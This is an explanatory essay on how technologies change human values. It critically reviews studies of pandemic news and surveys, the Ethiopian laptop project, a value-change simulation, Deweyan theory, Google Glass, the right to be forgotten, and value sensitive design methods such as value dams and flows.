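The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to look for value change over months rather than decades. Van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro (2022), in *COVID-19 and Changing Values*, used topic models to trace eleven values in pandemic news from six countries. They analysed 5,000 articles each from the United States and the United Kingdom, 4,296 from South Africa, and between 21,039 and 102,278 each from Japan, India and South Korea. For comparison, they also analysed 91,180 Reuters world news articles on all subjects from January 2016 to March 2020.

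In the Reuters articles, the share that addressed health and safety rose from below 10% to above 50% within three months. The shares for democracy, privacy and socio-economic equality fell well below their usual range. In the pandemic news, at least 60% of articles in every country addressed health and safety at first. This share dropped to about 40% between April and June 2020 and then levelled off, while most other values appeared more often. The researchers conclude that the pandemic caused a sudden shock to social values and that its long-term effects may well be limited.

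The early shock is clear, but the evidence for the recovery is weaker. The Reuters articles end in March 2020, so the later figures come only from news about COVID-19 and cannot show what happened in the news as a whole. The counting method may also explain part of the pattern. Most articles address only a few values, so when half of them suddenly concern health, other values are likely to appear less often even if people care about them just as much. The same effect weakens another of the study's results, that seven of ten values changed in the direction the researchers expected from Schwartz's theory. In that theory, some values become less important as opposing ones become more important, but a fixed amount of news coverage would produce some of those opposite changes by itself.

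Some of the topics are also imprecise. In the United States, the share of pandemic articles that addressed socio-economic equality rose from about 10% in early 2020 to around 40% between June and August. The killing of George Floyd on 25 May had drawn attention to the Black Lives Matter movement, and the researchers could not fully separate that subject from their equality topic. The conformity topic has a more basic problem, because its ten most prominent terms include "in order" and "order to", which probably come from the phrase "in order to" and not from discussion of obedience. The study's finding that conformity became more frequent in the three countries with more individualistic cultures therefore deserves little confidence.

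### Asking people directly

News articles mainly show social values, the ones people expect each other to respect. Surveys come closer to what individuals value themselves. Van de Poel and colleagues compared their counts from news articles with another team's survey, carried out in 24 countries at the beginning and end of 2020. The news and the survey moved in the same direction for only two of the eleven values when they measured change from before the pandemic, and for six when they measured change during it.

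They infer that the survey had captured changes during the pandemic, because its first interviews, held between 23 January and 11 March 2020, were too late to serve as a baseline. That may be right, but six matches are weak support, because tossing a coin for each value would produce at least six matches half the time.

For *Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?*, Reeskens, Muis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,281 Dutch people in May 2020 who had already answered the same questions in late 2017 or early 2018. For most items they calculated Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if respondents keep the same order from one survey to the next and about 0 if their old positions don't predict their new ones. It was 0.80 for how often people prayed and 0.68 for their place on the political left or right, but only 0.35 for whether experts should make decisions instead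 of the government.

Tau-b doesn't detect a change that shifts everyone's answers equally, so the researchers also compared averages. Trust in parliament and government rose, and so did concern about government surveillance. People became less likely to choose free speech and a say in government over order and stable prices as the country's most important aims. Overall, the researchers judge that values remained largely stable. They may have overestimated the stability somewhat, because younger people, whose answers tend to change more, dropped out of the panel more often.

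Survey answers also need interpreting. A respondent who valued privacy as much in 2020 as in 2017 could still answer differently because the government was discussing an app to trace infections and she had become more worried about surveillance. A respondent could also give the same answer twice while understanding the question differently each time.

Researchers also cannot use a questionnaire to discover a value they did not ask about. Topic models with anchor words have the same weakness, because researchers have to name a value before they can look for it. De Wildt and colleagues suggest that models without anchor words might detect unexpected values if enough of the texts discuss them. By then, many people would already have noticed those values.

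### Laptops in Ethiopia

Unlike these studies, *How Modernization Instigates Social Change* (Hansen, Postmes and colleagues, 2014) had a comparison group that the suspected cause had not reached. The study surveyed 573 Ethiopian children who received laptops through a development project and a matched group of 485 who did not, both before the laptops arrived and six months later. The laptops had medium to strong effects on the children's values and attitudes, particularly in rural areas. Children with laptops endorsed modern values more strongly, and their attitudes shifted towards gender equality. Their traditional values also grew stronger, so modern values did not simply replace traditional ones.

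According to UKrant, the University of Groningen newspaper, Hansen's explanation is that the children learned to act independently. In traditional Ethiopian lessons, children repeated together what the teacher said. With the laptops, they chose what to learn, taught themselves and each other, and had to solve technical problems without a helpdesk. A smaller comparison supports this explanation. After a year, 69 children who used laptops saw themselves as more independent and held individualist values more strongly. The researchers compared them with children who had never had a laptop and with 24 whose laptops had broken. The second group helps separate the effect of using a laptop from that of being given one.

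This is better evidence that a technology changed people's values than any of the text studies provide. But matching cannot remove every difference between two groups, and children in an aid project might give the answers they think its organisers want. Six months is also too short to show whether the change will last into adulthood.

The laptop and Dutch studies are also useful because other groups carried them out. CORDIS's *Design for changing values*, a list of publications from one European Union-funded project, includes both the energy and pandemic studies. Those two studies share two authors and a method, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

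### A simulated society

The same project also produced an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which simple agents follow rules and researchers observe the overall result. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, based it on an account derived from the philosopher John Dewey, in which values are tools for recognising and solving moral problems. The main rules are as follows:

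1. An agent chooses a technology to meet one of the society's needs. It prefers technologies that are acceptable by the society's values and that agents have often used before.
2. Using the technology can make a moral problem worse, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Agents notice a serious problem if their society has a value that helps them recognise it. Otherwise they notice it only when it becomes extreme.
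4. Agents who notice a problem can make the relevant value more important for a while, make it more important permanently, or try to invent an acceptable technology.
5. A value gradually disappears if the problems it helps to recognise stop occurring.

For example, a society that values only safety and reliability might choose coal over nuclear power. Its agents overlook the pollution until it becomes severe, and then sustainability emerges as a value. Coal may then become unacceptable, and someone may invent wind turbines. Noise from the turbines can start the process again.

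The researchers ran the simulation 7,168 times, varying six settings, such as how quickly a society forgets its values and how open it is to change. Societies that forgot their values quickly usually noticed problems late and suffered more severe ones. Societies that resisted change coped worst with large, sudden changes in their needs. More open societies had fewer recognised problems at any time, but they created more new problems and had more unnoticed ones. Sudden, large changes in values, which the researchers call moral revolutions, were more common after strong shocks and in societies with few values.

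These results show that the theory is coherent, in that its assumptions, once made precise enough for a computer, can together produce patterns that philosophers and historians have described. They do not show that the theory is true, because De Wildt and van de Poel did not compare the results with data from real societies or with models of rival theories, which might produce the same patterns. Some of the results also follow almost directly from the model's rules. For example, if agents without the right value notice only extreme problems, a society that keeps forgetting its values is bound to notice its problems late.

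One of the seven hypotheses failed, which shows that the rules did not guarantee every expected result. The researchers had expected lock-in, the continued use of a morally unacceptable technology, to result from value change combined with little innovation. Instead, it occurred under three combinations of settings. Where innovation was rare and agents changed their values only temporarily, societies escaped lock-in for a while and then fell back into it. Where agents changed their values permanently, longer periods of lock-in occurred even with frequent innovation, because finding a technology that fitted the new values took time.

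The model could not reproduce the best-known kind of lock-in, in which people keep using a technology even though a better one is available. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which remains standard because so many people have learned to type on it, although other layouts may be easier on the hands. Agents in the model always prefer an acceptable technology to an unacceptable one. To simulate this kind of lock-in, the researchers would have to let habit outweigh that preference.

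## How does use give rise to values that nobody had written down?

The agents in that simulation acquire new values because a programmer gave them rules for doing so. To explain how people acquire new values, van de Poel and Kudina (2022) also draw on Dewey in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*. They argue that people often sense that something is wrong with a technology before they can say what it is, and that trying to work out the problem can lead them to form new values or revise old ones.

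### From unease to inquiry

Dewey was more interested in the activity of valuing than in values themselves, and he divided valuing into two stages. People first react to a situation almost by instinct. They may then ask whether they ought to value what they have just enjoyed or disliked. "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability," he wrote. Dewey thought that answering this question includes acting on the answer, and that a judgement could therefore create a new value.

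Dewey used the word "value" for immediate reactions, for the results of judgements in particular cases, and for general ideas, such as health, that people carry over from earlier cases. Van de Poel and Kudina use it only for the general ideas, which they treat as tools for evaluating things, shared to some extent within a society. Dewey regarded these general values as hypotheses that people test in each new situation, because a value that worked before may not suit a new one.

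Van de Poel and Kudina's explanation of how technology can change values has five steps:

1. A technology creates an indeterminate situation, Dewey's term for one that people find unsettling before they can say what the problem is.
2. People react at once, with discomfort, anger or a feeling that something is wrong.
3. The reaction is in tension with a value that they already share.
4. The tension prompts an inquiry, in which people try to name the problem and then try out solutions.
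5. The inquiry ends when a solution settles the situation. If the solution fails, people have to try again.

People use existing values throughout the inquiry. Privacy, for example, helps them see what is at stake in an app that traces COVID-19 infections. It also suggests a design in which phones store the record of contacts instead of sending it to a central database. People can then use privacy to judge whether the design has solved the problem, although their understanding of it may have changed along the way.

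On this account, technology changes values indirectly, by creating situations that people may or may not find troubling. Only those who are troubled start to inquire, so a harm that makes nobody uneasy goes unexamined. In the invented benefits agency, claimants who assumed an eight-week delay was normal might never ask whether it was fair.

### Sharing four slices of bread

An inquiry can end in three ways, which van de Poel and Kudina illustrate with a lunch. Jane is very hungry, and she and her brother Bob have four slices of bread between them. She wants all four, but she also believes in sharing. On reflection she takes three, because she is hungrier than Bob and thinks that one slice would satisfy her if she were in his place. (The authors add that it would make sense for her to ask him.)

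If Jane's conclusion applies only to this lunch, she has reinterpreted justice for a single case, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. But if she and many other people keep finding it better to divide things by need than to divide them equally, their society may come to understand justice differently. Van de Poel and Kudina call this lasting change value adaptation. Some people may still keep the older understanding, or everyone may use both.

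Value emergence is the rise of a value that is not an adaptation of an earlier one. To illustrate it, van de Poel and Kudina imagine a society that has no value of justice or sharing. Hungry people keep whatever food they have, and the others get angry. Since the same person may have plenty one day and nothing the next, some people discover that sharing works better than keeping everything. Sharing is at first a "proto-value", a solution to one local problem. It becomes a full value when other people facing similar problems reach similar solutions and start to apply the idea elsewhere.

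Van de Poel and Kudina argue that people can feel unease without having a value that explains it. People will try their existing values first, but those values may not help. They offer this in reply to the objection that people always judge new situations by values they already have, so no value can be wholly new.

This answer is convincing about anger, which a hungry person can feel without any idea of justice. It is less convincing about how people later decide that sharing is "better", because they need some standard to judge by, even if it is only a wish to eat regularly and stop quarrelling. A new value therefore probably grows out of older interests, even if it is not adapted from an older value.

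### Google Glass

Google released Glass to selected users in 2013. The company had thought a lot about privacy, but mainly the wearer's, and it promised to put wearers "back in control" of their technology. It understood privacy as control over information, one of the meanings that van de Poel considered for the health app. Glass could have met every requirement for giving wearers control over their information and still have given the people around them no control over theirs.

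People near a wearer could not tell whether Glass was recording. They became suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms, and Glass acquired a reputation as "the end of privacy as we know it". *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) mentions headlines across the United States about attacks on wearers. It also repeats an April 2014 finding by the research firm Toluna that 72% of the public "hated" Glass because of privacy concerns. That figure is second-hand, and "hated" is probably looser than the wording of Toluna's question, but the hostility was clearly widespread.

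Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied how people discussed Glass online and what they took privacy to mean. The commenters' concerns went beyond control over information. According to van de Poel and Kudina's summary of the results, people connected privacy with building an identity, sharing experiences online, and the blurring of the line between remembering and forgetting. They also connected it with civil inattention, the courtesy by which strangers in public avoid taking much notice of each other. A diner who spent the meal wondering whether the camera was on may have lost this kind of privacy even if she never appears in any recording.

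The study is good evidence that Google's understanding of privacy was too narrow for the situations Glass created, but weaker evidence that the other understandings were new. People disliked being stared at long before Glass, and comments written after its release cannot show what the commenters thought beforehand. The commenters also chose to take part, and most had probably never met a wearer, since few people had the device.

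### Did the new understanding of privacy last?

Van de Poel and Kudina see mainly value dynamism in this case. They would call it adaptation to the extent that the new understandings spread from Glass to the wider debate about digital technology. (Terms differ even between works by the same author. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, uses "value dynamism" for all the ways in which technologies reaffirm, challenge or add to the meanings of a value, including lasting ones.)

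Later camera glasses provide a test of whether the understandings lasted. If they had, people would raise the same objections to each new model without having to work them out again. A writer for the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, however, predicted that Snap's camera glasses, Spectacles, would cause considerably less concern than Glass. She left open whether there would be a good moral reason for this or whether people had simply grown comfortable with being monitored. Her prediction is not evidence of how people reacted, but these are the right two explanations to separate.

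Meta began selling camera glasses under the Ray-Ban name in 2021, with a small light that comes on while the wearer is recording. The light addresses the complaint that bystanders cannot tell when they are on camera, but it gives them no control over the recording, because anyone who notices it still has to object aloud or walk away. It also does little to preserve civil inattention, the habit among strangers of politely ignoring each other, since a bystander now has to keep an eye on the glasses.

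People who quietly accept such glasses may think the light has solved the problem, may have returned to a narrower idea of privacy, or may object as strongly as before but no longer expect anyone to listen. Sales figures cannot distinguish these possibilities because they count only people who wanted the glasses. Researchers would have to ask the people being filmed, preferably using questions that bystanders were also asked in 2013. Without that comparison, it is clear that Glass led people to reinterpret privacy, but not that the change lasted.

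### The right to be forgotten

The next case lasted longer and affected the law. Van de Poel and Kudina describe the early internet as based on the value of remembering everything forever. Over some twenty years of use, this caused problems few had expected. A school might dismiss a teacher over an old Facebook photograph that showed bottles of alcohol. Someone who had served a sentence long ago might not find work because the conviction was the first thing an employer saw in a search. People felt that something was wrong and began asking companies to remove information about them.

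A "right to be forgotten" entered European law in 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union decided Mario Costeja González's case against Google. According to van de Poel and Kudina, the right expresses the value of not being defined by one's digital representation. They classify the case as value adaptation, because many separate disputes eventually changed a shared value.

The court case also shows how a local solution can become general, which their account leaves rather vague. *Understanding Value Change in the Energy Transition* (2022) combines Dewey's philosophy with institutional economics to describe this step. Individuals and groups first take a revised value into their beliefs and habits, then act together to build it into procedures, norms and incentives. Once a right exists in law, a person who wants a search result removed can rely on it without repeating the whole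 inquiry.

A reviewer of van de Poel and Kudina's article doubted that forgetting was a new value. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act had allowed people to leave some convictions behind them since 1974, and courts had long weighed celebrities' privacy against the public's right to information. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the case could be called value dynamism, in which people only had to find a new balance between old values, or value emergence, since forgetting seems to be the opposite of the value with which the internet began.

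The reviewer's examples also suggest that a new technology can create the need for a new right. Before search engines, most old information was hard to find, so people had the benefits of being forgotten without needing a right to it. Suppose a man with an old conviction applies for fifty jobs. Perhaps only one employer would find the conviction if that meant going through newspaper archives, but forty would if they only had to type his name into a search engine. The employers and the man can have the same values in both cases. But because searching has become easier, he now needs other people to give him the protection that the difficulty of searching used to provide.

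### Sustainability

Van de Poel and Kudina use sustainability as their example of how a value emerges. Plato and the Roman writer Columella worried about what farming and mining did to the land, and the term dates from 1713, when it referred to replanting German forests. Van de Poel and Kudina regard these early versions as a proto-value, which people used for particular local problems.

Until the 1960s, most people thought of economic and technological development as steady progress. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the harm pesticides did to wildlife, and other disasters weakened that belief, and television brought pictures of the damage into people's homes. Similar problems kept appearing around the world, and no existing value was adequate to them. Efficiency and prosperity were reasons to continue development, while preservation was a reason to stop it. Sustainability was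 a new value meant to reconcile development with the limits of the environment. It became a prominent part of the world's moral vocabulary after a United Nations commission published the Brundtland report on sustainable development in 1987.

This chronology is compatible with the topic-model study by de Wildt and colleagues, which found the concern in scientific articles from the 1970s, before authors commonly used the word. A proto-value would leave that kind of trace, because people would work on the problem before agreeing on a name for it.

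The same history also supports classifying the case as adaptation. Foresters in 1713 already wanted to take no more wood than would grow back. If that was sustainability, people in the twentieth century extended an existing value from forests to the planet. Van de Poel and Kudina write of a new aspect of a "previously existing notion". But they argue that sustainability became a shared concern and a general guide only in the twentieth century, so what existed earlier was not yet a value in their sense.

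The answer therefore depends on how broadly one describes the older idea and on how many people have to share an idea before it counts as a value. The authors set no threshold for either, and they say openly that their three cases only roughly correspond to the three kinds of change. One could ask whether people could have reached the same verdict with the values they had before. If a forester's rule, applied to the atmosphere, already condemns burning coal faster than nature can absorb the smoke, then "adaptation" is the better word. If the rule has to be combined with ideas about poorer countries and future generations before it gives an answer, there is more reason to speak of emergence. But this test also requires judgement, because any rule gives more answers when people interpret it generously. (Whether values themselves change or only people's awareness of them is a further question.)

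Whether sustainability is a new value or an extension of an existing one matters less to a system's designer than to a philosopher. Either way, someone planning a power station in 1950 would have had no requirement for sustainability. A very thoughtful planner might have extended an existing value to the new case, but could hardly have looked up one that nobody had yet formulated.

### Rival explanations

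Tsjalling Swierstra, whose work also draws on Dewey, explains how technology changes morality differently. He starts from moral routines, the habits of right and wrong that people normally follow without thinking, which he calls "cold" morality. A technology can disrupt a routine and start a "hot" ethical debate, which may or may not end in a new routine. The contraceptive pill, for example, unsettled traditional sexual morality by giving women the means to practise sexual autonomy.

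Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, think this leaves too much unexplained. People can change their routines without any disruption, as they would have if everyone had calmly adjusted to the pill. A technology can also cause alarm before it has changed any routine, as the mere possibility of a chip for selecting children's characteristics might. And new routines can arise beside old ones without replacing them, as different ideas of privacy did around Google Glass.

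One explanation is moral uncertainty. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) argues that a disruptive technology leaves people without enough reason to settle what they or others ought to do. His main example is the mechanical ventilator, which by the 1960s could keep some patients' hearts and lungs working indefinitely although their brains had little or no function. Doctors had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick, but they no longer knew what that required. In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he left it to doctors to define death. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria for what became known as brain death.

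Robert Baker, a historian and philosopher of medical ethics, compares moral revolutions to scientific ones. In his account, anomalies, or problems that do not fit the established morality, accumulate until dissidents overturn that morality. In nineteenth-century Britain, for instance, women campaigned for public lavatories against the Victorian idea of femininity. Nickel and colleagues object that Baker's emphasis on campaigners draws attention away from the invention of the flushing toilet. Van de Poel and Kudina try to incorporate Baker's idea into their own account, in which an anomaly is a tension between people's immediate reactions and their general values that local inquiries have failed to resolve.

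John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra offer a list of mechanisms in place of a single cause. A technology can:

- change people's options
- change the costs of their decisions
- enable new relationships
- change what people expect of each other within a relationship
- shift the balance of power
- alter how people perceive a situation

Contraception made sex outside marriage much less risky, and disapproval of it declined. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that concepts also shape such moral changes. The ventilator could keep a body going, but its moral effects depended partly on the concept of brain death. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, which Steinert co-wrote, likewise finds several mechanisms in four historical episodes of radical moral change.

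These explanations overlap, but they lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | What starts the change | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate situations | Unease in tension with a shared value | Complaints first, then revised or new values |
| Disrupted routines | The upsetting of a moral habit | Debate once the technology has changed what people do |
| Moral uncertainty | Not knowing which values apply, or how | Perplexity, and a search for guidance |
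| Moral anomalies | Problems that the established morality cannot absorb | Dissidents who campaign before any revolution |
| Six mechanisms | New options, costs, relationships or perceptions | Values that shift with circumstances, even if nobody is troubled |

The Ethiopian laptop study is a useful test because Hansen's explanation, that the children learned to act independently, does not require them to have found the laptops troubling. This explanation fits Danaher and Sætra's list better than it fits an account that begins with unease. Van de Poel and Kudina can accept this, since they say only that indeterminate situations are one of the main ways technology changes values. But the list is so broad that almost any moral change will match something on it, so it is easier to use it to explain a change afterwards than to predict one.

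Strong feeling about a technology is not enough to show that a new value is emerging. When car manufacturers used software to evade emissions tests, the public was indignant but not confused. Nickel and colleagues conclude that the software was not morally disruptive. Van de Poel and Kudina's account should lead to the same conclusion, because people's anger was consistent with values they already held.

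### When people cannot inquire together

Most of these accounts assume that people who disagree can still look for an answer together. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, questions the account of disruption that Nickel and colleagues build on that assumption. Lane argues that heated argument and personal discomfort are normal in healthy moral inquiry, so they cannot distinguish disruption from it. Lane also argues that Nickel and colleagues treat a group's uncertainty too much like the sum of its members' uncertainties. In Lane's view, social disruption is the loss of a deeper agreement in judgement, which people need before they can disagree productively.

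If Lane is right, the most disruptive technologies will not lead to new shared values, at least until people have restored that agreement. Nickel and colleagues suspect something similar about social media, where groups talk among themselves and clash with each other but hardly inquire together. Unease may then lead to several values instead of one. Nickel (2024) allows for this in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, arguing that new values may arise within one generation or setting without displacing the old ones, and that groups with different experiences may adopt values that are hard to reconcile.

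The accounts also differ over who is likely to be troubled. Nickel and colleagues found that moral uncertainty about the ventilator, the pill and the home pregnancy test arose first among users and prospective users. American adolescents, for instance, were often troubled by the prospect of using the pill because it raised questions about their own attitudes to casual sex. People less directly involved mostly took fixed positions. The record of uncertainty began well after each technology appeared, sometimes several years later.

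Google Glass disturbed the people around its wearers, who complained almost as soon as it was released. Someone who has to decide whether to use a technology, such as a doctor with a ventilator, may be unsure of her own obligations, and "moral uncertainty" describes her situation well. A diner sitting opposite someone wearing Glass has nothing to decide and is reacting to what another person is doing to her. Van de Poel and Kudina's broader notion of unease describes her reaction better.

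## Why do the conflicts so often involve people who do not use the system?

The diner sitting opposite someone wearing Google Glass is an indirect stakeholder, a person affected by a device she doesn't use. She did not buy it, took no part in testing it and has no settings to change, so its makers are unlikely to hear from her until she complains. Conflicts can involve people like her even when their values are not unusual, because product developers normally consult users well before they hear from anyone else.

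### Why their objections come late

Designers can usually identify a system's users, because somebody has to buy it, install it or log in. They have no list of the other people it will affect, and can overlook even those close at hand. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) describes how researchers who connected home offices to workplaces by video in the 1990s had to consider relatives who shared the room but did not belong to the work group. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues mention a stakeholder analysis of a phone app for public transport passengers, which identified bus drivers as a key group of indirect stakeholders.

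Indirect stakeholders are also usually missing from tests. Most past research on how people interact with computers studied direct stakeholders, often by watching users test a system. A doctor testing a medical records program can report that the search is slow. She is less likely to report that a patient would be upset to learn who can read the file, and the patient is not there to say so.

People who dislike a product can usually stop using it, and the company may notice the lost sale, but bystanders often have no such choice. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described this problem in 1890, when cameras had improved enough to photograph people secretly. Earlier photographers had needed their subjects to sit for a portrait, so people could refuse. A built-in way to refuse may not be enough, however. When researchers linked three workplace kitchens by video, they added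 an off switch, but roughly 20% of people kept voicing privacy concerns for as long as the system ran.

Some effects appear only when many people use a system. Suppose a woman passes 200 strangers a day. If one person in 1,000 wears camera glasses, she passes a wearer about once every five days, but if one in 20 does, she passes ten a day. A trial with a few dozen wearers could show how she reacts to one wearer, but not what it is like to pass ten every day. Similarly, residents near wind turbines cannot judge the noise until the turbines are running.

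These reasons explain why indirect stakeholders tend to object late. They do not show that conflicts involving them are more common than conflicts among users, which can be just as serious.

### Three kinds of value tension

A value tension can arise within one person, between people or groups, or between two understandings of the same value. In the 2006 study, for example, researchers asked people about a camera that filmed a university plaza. One interviewee, who valued both safety and privacy, thought that recording the video would make students safer but worried that someone could put an embarrassing clip on the internet.

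Tension can arise between groups even if each person's own values don't conflict. The 2017 survey describes a study of email use in an ecovillage, a community founded to live sustainably. Email was convenient for members who had it, but it conflicted with the community's commitment to equal access to information, because some members had little money or technical skill. Members who rarely used email were indirect stakeholders, since they could miss what the others were discussing.

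People can also disagree while using the same word. Some of those asked about the plaza thought nobody can expect privacy in a public place, while others thought privacy depends on knowing who is watching.

The remedy depends on the kind of tension. Someone torn between safety and privacy may be content with a setting she can change from day to day. A setting helps less in a conflict between groups if only one group controls it, as when the wearer of camera glasses decides whether to record. If people understand a value differently, designers first have to discover the disagreement. They could miss it with a questionnaire that asked only whether privacy matters, because almost everyone might say yes.

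### A camera above a plaza

The plaza study compared the judgements of direct and indirect stakeholders in the same system. Friedman and her colleagues mounted a high-definition camera on a university building overlooking a plaza. In an office below, they covered the window with a 50-inch screen that showed the same view live. They wanted to know whether a screen could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. A separate user study measured how well people in the office recovered from mild stress, as well as their task performance and mood. Even favourable results from that study could not show what people in the plaza thought of being on the screen.

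The researchers therefore surveyed 750 people in the plaza. Only 22% said that the display violated their privacy, but 55% objected to showing the video in at least one of seven places, ranging from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world. Of those who thought the display violated their privacy, 36% said that it would still do so even if a large sign announced the camera.

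The researchers also interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each with equal numbers of men and women. One group was in the plaza, and another sat in the office watching the screen. The other two sat in the same office and imagined the screen, one while looking through the real window and the other while facing a closed curtain. The table shows the percentage of people in the first two groups who said it was "not all right" to show the video in various places.

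| Where the video is shown | Men watching | Men in the plaza | Women watching | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An office with a window in the same building | 0% | 27% | 27% | 33% |
| An apartment half a mile away | 0% | 21% | 53% | 47% |
| Thousands of local homes | 7% | 27% | 47% | 50% |
| Millions of homes around the world | 0% | 40% | 47% | 50% |

Men objected much less when they were watching than when they were in the plaza, while women objected about equally in both roles. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and bring that concern to more of their roles. The reasons people gave fit this explanation but do not establish it.

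Men who only imagined the screen answered much like the men in the plaza. For example, 40% of those at the real window and 47% of those facing the curtain objected to showing the video in the apartment, compared with none of the men who had the screen in front of them. Something about using the display, perhaps enjoying the view, seems to have made the video more acceptable to them. If so, designers who spend months with a working prototype may become worse at noticing what would trouble other people.

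When asked directly, 23% of the men at the screen said that the display violated people's privacy, about the same share as among the men in the plaza (21%). Yet none of the men at the screen said that it was wrong to show the video in the office. Some of them evidently saw a violation and accepted it, so educating users about privacy would not necessarily lead them to protect bystanders.

Each of these percentages is based on about 15 people, so one man's answer could shift it by about seven points. The difference between the two groups of men is stronger evidence than any single row because it was statistically significant across all seven places. The plaza interviewees also gave answers similar to those of the 750 survey respondents. But 90% of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25, and the questions drew attention to privacy rather than to possible benefits such as security. The researchers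 accept that their results may be an upper limit on people's concern. They found a similar pattern in a follow-up study in Stockholm, according to the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006).

Some people found the display more acceptable when more viewers could see it. Among people whose answers varied by place, 80% objected to showing the video in a single apartment nearby, but only 66% objected to showing it in thousands of local homes. Some interviewees found one unknown watcher more sinister than a crowd, and a crowd might include someone who could help in an emergency.

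The study also suggests that a more varied group of users can partly make up for absent bystanders. A team that tested the screen only on men in the office would have heard almost no objections and missed the many that women would have raised. Researchers had mostly missed such differences. Friedman and her colleagues searched 1,574 papers on human–computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 that reported evidence about privacy, none of which compared men and women.

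### Value dams and flows

Designers who know about a tension still have to choose among features. Miller, Friedman, Jancke and Gill introduced a method for making that choice in a 2007 study of groupware, software that helps people work together. They were developing a system for programmers at a large software company to share code and knowledge. *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a University of Washington course handout on value sensitive design, presents the study as evidence that the approach can work in industry.

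The system created a tension between awareness and privacy. Programmers who contributed code wanted to know whether anyone found it useful, but a system that recorded everything could reveal who had needed to look up what. The researchers surveyed the stakeholders about such benefits and harms and sorted the features as follows:

1. A feature that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose is a value dam, and the designers remove it.
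2. Among the remaining features, one that a large percentage of stakeholders want is a value flow, and the designers give it priority.

Yetim (2011) quotes the main results in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*. At least 11% of respondents strongly agreed that logging searches compromised their privacy, and at least 11% strongly agreed that logging queries did, so both features were dams. The two flows were showing people how often others used their contributions, which 76% of respondents wanted, and how their peers ranked their posts, which 65% wanted. The team decided to record how often people used a piece of code and to let them rank content, but not to record who made searches or queries.

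These percentages are survey results, not cut-offs the researchers announced. According to Friedman and colleagues, later projects have treated strong opposition from about 7% to 10% of stakeholders as enough for a dam, but the right threshold is still an open question. They give no figure for a flow, only "a good percentage".

The method treats opposition and support differently because its inventors wanted to protect minorities. If designers simply counted votes, the 11% who felt that search logs exposed them would lose to any larger group that found the logs useful. The dam gives the minority something close to a veto. This is reasonable if the feature threatens the objectors' rights, but less so if the feature protects somebody else. For instance, a tenth of a hospital's staff might strongly oppose a log of who opens patients' files, some of them perhaps because they look at files they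 have no reason to see.

The researchers worked with the company on its policies as well as the software, including whether managers would reward contributors in annual performance reviews. A programmer might be happy to see how often colleagues use her code but unhappy if her manager used the same number to set her pay. The features and the policies together determined whether the system put her reputation at risk.

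### What changes when a group is added

An invented example shows how much the method depends on whom the designers ask. A clinic is considering software that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It first surveys 60 doctors and 40 nurses about four features, and later surveys 100 patients as well. A feature is a dam if at least 10% of respondents strongly object to it. If it is not a dam and at least 60% want it, it is a flow. Each pair of numbers gives how many people strongly object, then how many want the feature.

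| Feature | 60 doctors | 40 nurses | 100 patients | Result for staff only | Result with patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the note automatically | 3 / 52 | 1 / 32 | 6 / 66 | Flow | Flow |
| Keep the recording for a year | 4 / 42 | 2 / 28 | 40 / 20 | Flow | Dam |
| Give patients a pause button | 3 / 20 | 1 / 16 | 2 / 90 | Neither | Flow |
| Report the length of consultations to managers | 25 / 10 | 8 / 12 | 3 / 20 | Dam | Dam |

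Among the staff, 6% strongly object to keeping recordings and 70% want to keep them. When patients are included, 23% strongly object (46 of 200) and only 45% want to keep them, while support for the pause button rises from 36% to 63%. The results changed only because patients were added; the staff's answers and the software stayed the same. The clinic could have followed the method correctly the first time and still chosen to keep recordings that four in ten patients strongly oppose.

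The number of patients surveyed also matters. Suppose the clinic surveys only ten, and they answer in the same proportions. Four strongly object to keeping recordings, bringing the total to 10 of 110 people, or 9%. This is below the clinic's threshold, and 65% of the respondents still want the feature, so it remains a flow. With a threshold of 7%, which is also within the range that researchers have used, it would be a dam. A clinic could truthfully say that it had consulted patients even though their answers had no effect on the outcome.

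The clinic could avoid this by calculating the percentage of strong objectors in each group separately and removing any feature that reaches the threshold in at least one group. The figure for patients would then be 40% whether the clinic had asked ten of them or a hundred. But in a group of ten, one objector would be enough to block a feature, so the outcome would depend on how finely the clinic divided people into groups.

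The list may still be incomplete even with patients on it. A patient who describes her sister's illness puts information about the sister in the recording. The sister does not use the software, is not a patient at the clinic and may never find out. The clinic cannot realistically survey everyone patients might mention, but it could ask some people to imagine being in the sister's place. Researchers did something similar with a phone app that lets parents monitor teenagers. Participants first took the role of a parent whose child had the app, then of a parent whose child was friends with a teenager who had it.

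### Who decides whose values count?

Yetim, an information systems researcher, argues that value sensitive design had no explicit method for identifying stakeholders, and that its case studies did not explain how the researchers had identified them. He also asks who sets the threshold for a dam, and what happens if respondents misunderstand a feature or mean different things by privacy. The groupware survey collected many people's views, but stakeholders still had a limited part in the design because the company's management did not value participatory design, in which stakeholders help make the decisions.

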